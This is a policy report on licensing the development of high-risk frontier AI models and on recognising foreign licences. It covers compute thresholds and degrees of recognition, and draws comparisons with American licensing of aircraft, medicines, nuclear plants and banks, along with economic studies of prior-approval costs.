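# Licensing the Development of High-Risk AI, and Recognising Licences Issued Abroad

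## What a licence is, and what it means to recognise a foreign one

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license airlines, drug makers, nuclear plants and banks. Since 2023 researchers and legislators have proposed licensing the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly because some of the harm such models might do would be too severe to put right afterwards. These companies sell to customers in many countries, so governments would also have to decide how much a licence from one country should count in another.

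Suppose a developer is based in state A, which requires a licence to release a very large AI model, and the developer holds one. A's regulator checked how the company protects its systems against theft, reviewed its safety test results and attached conditions on who may use the model. The developer now wants to offer the same model in state B, which has its own licensing law. B's regulator could repeat the whole examination, allow the model on the basis of A's licence, or do something in between. If B gives legal effect to a licence, certificate or test result that A issued, B *recognises* it. A is then the home state and B the host state.

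### Training, weights and deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrows the term to those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the making of such a model into three stages. First, the developer buys or rents a large cluster of specialised chips. Second, the developer uses the chips to train the model. The model starts as a set of random numbers, called parameters or weights, which the chips adjust repeatedly while processing enormous amounts of data, until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Third, the developer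 deploys the model, which means putting it to use. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access through a website. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, as Meta did with its Llama models.

This matters to state B because A's regulator can still order the developer to switch the service off if the weights stay on a server in A, but nobody can recall published weights. Weights can also leak without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the first LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

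Developers who publish model weights often attach a different kind of licence, a private permission from the owner of the work, usually based on copyright. The Responsible AI License, for instance, restricts what people may do with a model. A model can carry a generous copyright licence and still be unlawful to release because the public authority has not authorised it.

### What a licence is not

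US federal law defines "license" very broadly. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and even exemptions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades AI governance in tiers, has a single indicator for "approval, licensing or filing requirements", so it groups states whose regulators can refuse a model with states whose regulators only keep a list. It is more useful to define a licence narrowly, as existing only where the activity may not begin until the authority consents.

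Registration is a duty to notify an authority, without having to wait for its approval. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of a model with "systemic risk". S. 2938, a US Senate bill of 2025, is harder to classify. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the bill's duties, which include handing over detailed information about training and architecture. Violators would pay at least $1,000,000 a day. This prohibition resembles a licence requirement, but it does not by itself require an official to approve a deployment first.

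ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines certification and related terms. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product, process or organisation fulfils stated requirements. Ways of doing this include testing, inspection and auditing. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against the requirements. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the requirements are fulfilled, whereas a company's statement about itself is a declaration. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a testing or auditing body is competent and impartial. None of these is a permission, so a company without a certificate may lose customers but breaks no law by carrying on, unless a statute makes the certificate compulsory.

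Export permission allows a technology to leave the country or reach foreigners. The developer in A may need it as well as its licence, since a model can be lawful at home but barred from sale to B. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls stopped access to two models from the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Access resumed on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

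Courts make developers pay for harm only after it has happened, and fines for breaking safety rules also come after the fact. A licence comes earlier and puts the burden of proof on the developer. USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* notes that the applicant generally has to show that it is eligible. Under the draft bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (October 2026), independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department, and only a federal judge, at the department's request, could halt a model. So when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a licensing law would keep it off the market, while the draft bill would leave it on. Such cases could be common. In 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy.

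### The life of a licence

The developer in A first submits an application with supporting evidence. The amount of evidence required depends on the scheme. The most demanding kind of scheme is approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as a system in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. For AI, Smith expects the requirements to cover security of the weights against outside thieves and disloyal staff, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring after release.

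The decision need not be a plain yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes for a model, which would fit a licence well:

- release without extra restrictions, if severe risk is very unlikely;
- release with careful monitoring, perhaps for twelve months, if the tests leave real uncertainty;
- release with safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning (further training on new data), if some uses are dangerous and others safe;
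- no release.

Delay can hurt an applicant as much as refusal. The Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to decide within a reasonable time, a vague standard. Some statutes go further and treat an agency's silence as approval. Under American drug law in the 1940s, for example, an application to sell a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day unless the regulator acted.

Once the licence is in force, the developer reports incidents and the regulator checks that the conditions are met. The assessment may also need repeating, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its release. At the end of the term, the developer applies for renewal. Under the US Act, if the developer applies on time and the activity is of a continuing nature, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides.

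Before a US agency suspends a licence, which interrupts the permission, or revokes it, which ends the permission, it must give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. For frontier models, the safety exception might apply so often that the rule has little effect, since danger to the public is the reason for requiring a licence. The developer can appeal to a court against a failure to act as well as a refusal, because American courts review "agency action" and the Act defines that term to include a failure to act.

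### What the authority can license

Either an activity or an entity can be the object of a licence, and in AI there are at least six candidates:

- The company. The authority judges whether the organisation is fit to do this work at all.
- The training run. The developer needs consent before the chips start. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a licence for deployment alone may come too late, because thieves can take a model before release and developers already use it internally.
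- The model. The authority approves one particular set of weights, and has to decide how much later modification it will tolerate before calling the result a new model.
- The release. The same weights may be acceptable behind a monitored website and unacceptable as a free download.
- The data centre. The owner of the chips needs permission to host large training runs.
- The auditor. Government licenses a private body, often under the name of independent verification organisation (IVO), to assess developers.

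A state can combine these. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would obtain a development licence to train a model in one of them, then apply again before offering the finished model to customers. A September 2026 US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also combines two requirements. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models would need approval before deployment.

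The choice of what to license is important for recognition and easy to overlook. Suppose jurisdiction A licenses companies and jurisdiction B licenses models. A's licence certifies that the developer is a responsible organisation, but B's regulator still has no finding about the model it must assess.

### The compute threshold

A licensing law has to define which models it covers before anyone can test them. Legislators therefore use the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for capability. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which legal duties apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 in the reporting rules of US Executive Order 14110, which the government has since revoked. Neither threshold triggers a licence requirement, but a licensing law could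 use the same method.

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction.

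Suppose A requires a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and B for models trained with more than 10^25. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so it requires a licence in B but not in A. Its developer therefore has no licence from A for B to recognise. A larger model, with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens, needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations and requires a licence in both.

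The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the AI Act, accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, the larger model's true total could be as low as 8.4 × 10^25, which is below the higher threshold. The developer can also estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation come to about 10^23 operations. A regulator that can inspect the data centre could use this method to check the developer's figure.

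The guidelines also specify which computing counts. A developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten must include the computing for all 100. But a developer that uses a large model to train a smaller one (distillation) may leave out the computing that trained the large model. A small model can therefore gain much of a large model's ability and still fall below the threshold.

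### Degrees of recognition

B can rely on A's licence to different degrees. The weakest arrangement is the *sharing of evidence*, in which A's regulator sends over its file, including test reports and incident records, and B's regulator does its own review under its own law. B gives up almost nothing except some freedom in handling the file, because A will want confidential information protected. The developer gains less than it might hope, because it still faces a full second procedure.

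With *acceptance of test results*, B treats a test from a laboratory in A as if its own laboratory had run it. B gives up the right to insist on a repeat, but it still applies its own standard, so it can refuse a model that A allowed on the same result. This arrangement requires B to trust A's laboratories, which accreditation can support. It also requires tests that give the same result whichever laboratory runs them, and AI tests are weak in this respect. Anderljung and colleagues listed standardisation among the things that evaluations still lacked, and described drawing out a new model's capabilities as something of an art.

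*Validation* is a shortened review. B's regulator checks the parts of A's work that worry it most, perhaps the tests for biological weapons or for performance in B's own language, and then issues its own licence. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, validation instead means confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended use.) Because B does not repeat the full examination, it will miss any mistake A made in the parts it did not check. B still sets the conditions of its licence and can revoke it.

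Under *equivalence*, B examines A's rules instead of individual models. If B finds that those rules, though different from its own, achieve the same protection, a developer that complies with them counts as complying with B's. B gives up requiring its own way of achieving that protection and reviewing each case. The finding applies to A's legal system as it was when B assessed it, so B has to monitor whether A amends its law or stops enforcing it, and withdraw the finding if A does.

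*Automatic acceptance* is the strongest degree of recognition. A's licence is valid in B from the day A grants it, and B's regulator makes no decision. People in B are still exposed to the harm if A's regulator was careless or too lenient with a national champion. B would be wise to keep an emergency power to suspend the model on its own territory, and to settle in advance that a suspension in A takes effect in B at once.

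B can do most of this alone, by putting it in its own statute. For A to accept B's results, certificates or licences in return, the two states usually sign a treaty called a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). An MRA can cover only test results or go as far as automatic acceptance, so one cannot tell from the name how much either state has conceded.

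## How aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and banks came to be licensed

Proposals to license AI developers borrow mostly from aviation, medicines and nuclear power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which analyses how such rules would fare in American courts, uses these three as its models. Banking is a useful fourth model because a bank regulator licenses a company and mostly leaves its products alone. All four procedures described below are American. The four regulators started out with very different abilities to tell safe from unsafe, and this shaped the kind of licence each issued.

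### Aircraft

By the 1920s many Americans feared chaos in the skies because nobody checked aircraft or pilots. Businesses that hoped to make money from flying pressed the government for safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first regulator by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates and investigate accidents, as well as to foster the industry.

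The first regulations followed on 31 December. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce now needed a licence, as did their pilots and mechanics. The new Aeronautics Branch could not examine everyone at once, so people who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on until 1 July while they waited for a decision. Those who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

The Branch also offered manufacturers a *type certificate*, which approves a design. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* describes how the Buhl company applied on 31 January 1927 for its Airster, a three-seat biplane, and received a certificate 57 days later. An application had to contain drawings, a balance diagram, a description of the engine and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. The Branch checked that the aircraft matched the documents and then required flight tests. Afterwards the manufacturer swore every quarter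 that no aircraft built under the certificate deviated from it. The type certificate was optional, but a manufacturer without one had to put each aircraft through the same analysis and tests.

The first aviation regulator could measure much of what it needed to. Engineers knew how to calculate the load on a wing, and a test pilot would soon find out whether an aircraft handled badly. The Branch mainly lacked money and staff. In October 1927 it issued a handbook of minimum engineering standards to speed up certification. It had issued 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927 and 287 by mid-January 1930, according to a second FAA biography, *William P MacCracken Jr*.

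Today a new airliner needs three certificates. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, explains that the type certificate covers the design, the *production certificate* covers the factory, and the *airworthiness certificate* covers each finished aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out seven phases for the first two:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies for both certificates. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes a first risk assessment.
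2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", which is the set of rules this particular design must meet. It can add special conditions, grant exemptions or accept a different feature that gives equivalent safety.
3. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance. The FAA checks that the proposed method is technically sound.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system.
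5. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests. The FAA inspects the prototypes, authorises the official test flights and oversees them.
6. A final board confirms that the design has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate.
7. A second board examines whether the factory can turn out identical aircraft, and the FAA issues the production certificate.

Both sides have therefore agreed, before the official tests begin, on the rules and on how to show that the aircraft meets them. This works less well for new technology, because there may be no suitable rule. The FAA then writes special conditions for that design. Elias reports that the agency has relied more on special conditions as flight-deck automation and electronic flight controls have changed.

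The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for an amended type certificate. It allows an amendment if it judges that the changes do not require a substantially complete new investigation. Successive amendments can change a design considerably. The Boeing 737 received its first type certificate in December 1967, and Elias counts a dozen amended certificates over the following five decades.

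A manufacturer can start building with only a type certificate, but then the FAA has to inspect every aircraft itself. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency normally stops these inspections after six months. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without further proof. The production certificate has no fixed term, and its holder cannot transfer it to another company.

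Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects. The FAA looks for patterns in the reports and can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which orders every operator of that aircraft type to inspect, repair or replace a part. This resolves most problems, and Elias describes suspension or revocation of a type certificate as rare. However, the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2009) allows the FAA to reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer at any time, and to change, suspend or revoke certificates.

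### The manufacturer's own staff as inspectors

The FAA delegates part of this work to private people and organisations, which it calls designees. *Aviation Safety* (2004), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that about 13,600 designees carried out the vast majority of the FAA's safety certification activities. According to Elias, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff in 2021 and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliners, had about 40 staff.

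Delegating these checks is as old as the licence, and the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) dates it to at least 1927. In the 1940s the government appointed individual engineers and inspectors, many of them employees of the companies they checked. In the 1950s the government began delegating to whole organisations because the industry had outgrown the regulator. The 2005 rule merged the various schemes into Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company and a unit of at least two people inside it does the checking on the FAA's behalf.

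In law, the unit's members represent the FAA while they do this work and act independently of their employer. Their authority is much easier to remove than a licence, because the FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason. The company cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals about certificates.

The unit can issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, but according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, it may not issue the original type certificate for a new design. It can still make many of the technical findings that lead up to one. The FAA stays directly involved in testing new and unusual features.

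Supporters of the 2005 rule argued that it would lighten the FAA's workload and help it keep up with demand for certification. Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions. Critics pointed to past problems with designees and wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that this was not self-certification. That is legally correct, but the people in the unit are still paid by the company whose aircraft they approve. Legal independence was not enough by itself, so Congress made it unlawful in 2020 to put undue pressure on them, and in 2022 the FAA required companies to investigate and report every allegation of interference.

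Boeing's case shows how the FAA can withdraw a delegation and later restore it. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults (FAA, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft. Both found comparable production quality over eight months, and the FAA returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026. This comparison is better evidence than the FAA's 2005 assertion that designees' approvals were as good as its own. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and it covered only whether finished aircraft matched the approved design, not whether company staff are too lenient about the design itself.

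### Medicines

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. *Certified Safe* describes how, in 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company used diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, to make a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's laboratory tested the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates across the country. Over 100 people had died by the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) retrieved what was left. Even then, the FDA was relying on a labelling offence, because the product was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

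The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, which they could then sell if the FDA did not object within sixty days. Feeding the elixir that had prompted the law to animals would have exposed the poison, but the FDA had no comparably reliable way to find out whether a drug worked, or whether it did rare or delayed harm. Researchers began to adopt the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, only after a British trial of streptomycin in 1948.

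In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day review period each time. She was still asking for data in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. But the company had already given more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors for "investigational" use, which required no permission. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the US at 17.

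Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. They gave the FDA control over human trials, extended its time for review to 180 days and ended the automatic approval of drugs to which it had not objected in time. They also required proof that a drug works. That requirement owed more to Senator Kefauver's earlier hearings on drug prices and advertising claims than to thalidomide, which had been a failure of safety. It was possible because controlled trials were by then a usable method.

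Today a company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then files an *investigational new drug application* with the results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold, but an ethics board must also approve it. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

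The company then submits a marketing application. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it aims to finish the review in ten months, or six if the drug has priority. Its staff reanalyse the trial data, inspect factories and trial sites, and settle the wording of the label with the company. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, which is small compared with the cost of the trials.

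Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people could therefore show no cases of a side effect that affects about 1 in 1,000 patients, which would harm about 1,000 people if a million took the drug. For this reason, companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and must report any that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days. The FDA can demand further studies or restrict who may supply the drug.

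Taking an approved drug off the market can be slow. The FDA must offer the company a hearing, unless the health secretary finds an imminent hazard and suspends approval at once. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit. Its approval ended in April 2023.

### Nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept reactors and their fuel in government hands, chiefly to protect the secrets of the bomb. The Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government wanted a civilian industry but feared both the spread of weapons material and an accident near a town. It introduced licensing because of these fears, rather than in response to deaths. Like the Aeronautics Branch, the Commission had to promote the industry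 it regulated. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

In 1954 the regulator could measure radiation very precisely and calculate how a chain reaction would behave, but it had no record of commercial reactors to use in estimating how often one would fail. So it asked applicants to assume a severe accident and show that a sealed containment building and distance from homes would limit the public's exposure. The first full attempt to calculate accident probabilities for American plants came out only in 1975.

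The Commission also licensed each plant in two steps. An applicant needed a *construction permit*, based on a preliminary design and a study of the site, and later an *operating licence*, based on the final design. An independent committee of experts reviewed the safety case, and the public could object at a hearing. The weakness of this arrangement appeared almost immediately. In 1956 the Commission permitted construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its expert committee had said there was too little information to be sure the reactor would operate safely there. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company would still have to prove safety before operating the reactor. The Commission let the reactor start, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

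The two steps could hurt owners too, because a company might spend billions on a plant before learning whether it could run it. In 1989 the NRC added another route with two main parts. Under *design certification*, it approves a standard reactor design that later applicants can use without arguing about it again. A *combined licence* permits construction and, if the finished plant passes tests written into the licence, operation. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that the first of the plant's two new reactors had passed its tests.

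NuScale's small reactor shows how long approval can take and how much it can cost. NuScale applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in early 2023. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of work preparing the application. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its own staff. By the time the design was certified, NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed a new approval. That review took under two years, presumably helped by the earlier work, and ended in May 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

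An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can apply to extend it. NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant. The NRC can amend, suspend or revoke the licence, and can order an immediate shutdown if needed for safety. An owner that loses permission to operate must still cool the fuel and dismantle the plant.

### Banks

The federal bank licence, or charter, originated in the Civil War. In the early 1860s state-chartered banks issued thousands of different banknotes, some of them nearly worthless, and the government urgently needed buyers for its bonds. The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 addressed both problems. A new official, the Comptroller of the Currency, could charter national banks, which had to back their notes with federal bonds deposited at the Treasury.

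The Comptroller could count the bonds, the capital the owners had paid in and the cash in the vault, but it was harder to judge whether borrowers would repay, so examiners visited the banks and read their books. About 9,000 banks failed in the early 1930s, which made the limits of these checks obvious. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to protect depositors, and most new banks have since needed its consent as well.

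The founders of a national bank now apply to the Comptroller's office with a business plan, financial projections and the names of the proposed owners, directors and managers. The office checks their finances, experience and any criminal record, and aims to decide on a complete application within 120 days. After preliminary approval, the founders normally have a year to raise the capital and 18 months to open the bank, and examiners inspect it before it opens. A buyer who later wants control of the bank must notify the regulator, which can object.

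Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The basic rule compares it with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million in business loans weighted at 100 per cent and $100 million in mortgages weighted at 50 per cent has risk-weighted assets of $150 million. Its common equity, the safest kind of capital, must be at least 4.5 per cent of that, or $6.75 million, before extra buffers. The bank can make new loans without asking permission as long as it stays within such limits. In exchange, examiners return every 12 to 18 months and the regulator sees its accounts every quarter.

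Banking also has the most developed procedure for ending a licence. Regulators must tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. If its equity drops to 2 per cent of total assets, they generally have 90 days to close it or justify another course. The authority that chartered the bank closes it, and the FDIC takes over, often selling the deposits and branches to another bank over a weekend. Customers can usually reach their insured money by the next working day. However, reported capital can be a poor guide to a bank's condition. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum before its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed it the next day.

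### The four licences side by side

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear plants | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the regulator licenses** | Design, factory and each aircraft | Human trials, then the drug for stated uses | Construction and operation of a plant; optionally a standard design | The company, with checks on its owners and managers |
| **Stage** | Before production and before each aircraft enters service | Before human trials and before sale | Before construction and before operation | Before opening, then continuous supervision |
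| **Whose evidence** | Manufacturer's tests, checked by the FAA and by designees on the manufacturer's staff | Company's trials, reanalysed by the FDA | Applicant's safety analysis, reviewed by NRC staff and outside experts | Founders' plans and the bank's accounts, checked by examiners |
| **Who pays** | Manufacturer for its tests and designees; public budget for FAA staff | Company for trials and application fees; public budget for part of the FDA's costs | Applicant, including hourly fees for most NRC review work | Founders for the application; banks for supervision, through regular charges |
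| **How long** | 5 to 9 years for a new type, 3 to 5 for an amended one | Usually years of trials, then a target of 8 or 12 months including the filing check | About 4 years for Vogtle's combined licence; about 3.5 for NuScale's first technical review | Target of 120 days for preliminary approval; up to 18 months to open |
| **How permission ends** | Suspension or revocation; withdrawal of a delegation at any time | Withdrawal after the offer of a hearing; immediate suspension for imminent hazard | Suspension, revocation or shutdown order; duties continue until dismantling | Closure by the chartering authority, then sale or winding-up by the FDIC |
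| **What the regulator could measure at the start** | Loads, balance and behaviour in flight | Poisonousness in animals; effectiveness only later | Radiation and reactor physics, but not the frequency of accidents | Capital, bonds and cash, but loan quality only roughly |

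## What studies since 1973 show about the costs and benefits of prior approval

Regulators that can refuse a product prevent some harm, but they also delay useful products and discourage companies from developing others. Economists have measured the delay much better than the prevention, because nobody observes the injuries that a refused product would have caused. Most of the evidence comes from American drug regulation, which Congress tightened abruptly in 1962, allowing researchers to compare the years before and after.

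### New drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed the whole fall to the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

To reach this conclusion, he had to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. His model was

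n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N the number already developed and N* the number companies would like to have available. N* rises with prescription sales and spending on doctors. Each year companies close a fraction k, about two-thirds, of the gap between N* and N. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced.

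Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if they were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they would have prescribed the bad drugs less as they gained experience. But new drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four, with only a small drop in price. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. By his estimate, the amendments cost patients $300–400 million a year in benefits from the lost drugs and about $50 million through weaker price competition, while saving them at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

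His method has a serious weakness. The model includes only demand, so its estimate of regulation's effect also includes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and companies might have adopted the newer, costlier safety tests anyway.

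They used Britain as a comparison because it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If the other causes affected both countries equally, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Their regressions show that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total rise. This may be an underestimate, since Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies developed drugs for the American market. However, they had only two years of British figures from before the change. I would trust their estimate that regulation caused more than a third of the decline over Peltzman's estimate that it caused all of it.

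The FDA objected on different grounds, saying that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years (Seidman, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1977). Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a stronger objection at Senate hearings in 1973, arguing that sales do not measure medical worth because doctors often prescribe badly. As Seidman notes, a doctor generally learns little from experience without large controlled experiments, so steady sales might mean only that nobody had found out which drugs were useless.

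Nelson also pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. One drug cannot settle the argument, but this case shows why the number of missing drugs is a poor measure of what patients lost.

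### Faster review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The paper calls the second figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the new system and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. But these bounds hold only if the estimates of harm from each drug are right, and the harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, is disputed.

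Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times, according to Harvard Magazine. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later* reports that, of 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004, the FDA approved 97 in those two months. Of those 97, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

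If the difference arose because difficult drugs take longer to review, and not because reviews were rushed, drugs approved after the deadline should have done even worse. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that they did much better. In the FDA's own figures, the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The percentages correspond to only about 14 drugs in one group and 7 in the other, so reclassifying a few cases would change the result considerably.

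Both findings could be right. Faster review may have helped patients on average while the deadlines led to some bad approvals. The value of speed also depends heavily on circumstances. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later analysis of the same trade-off, finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, when the pandemic made each month of delay unusually harmful.

### Devices and reactors

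Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first companies with a new kind of medical device spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in regulatory approval than the companies that followed them. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, she estimated that this delay cost $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for pioneers. Approval times for devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. The regulator may instead have needed time to work out what evidence to ask for, and not had to repeat that work for later companies.

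Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared medical device types for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with types for which it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technology, especially from smaller firms, and to lower prices for procedures that used the devices. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, on an earlier version of the study, reports that safety can improve too. It estimates that up to $55 billion in benefits is lost each year if the same relationship holds for about 2,500 other device types. That assumption is doubtful because the FDA had relaxed the rules for established devices, whose risks it presumably understood well.

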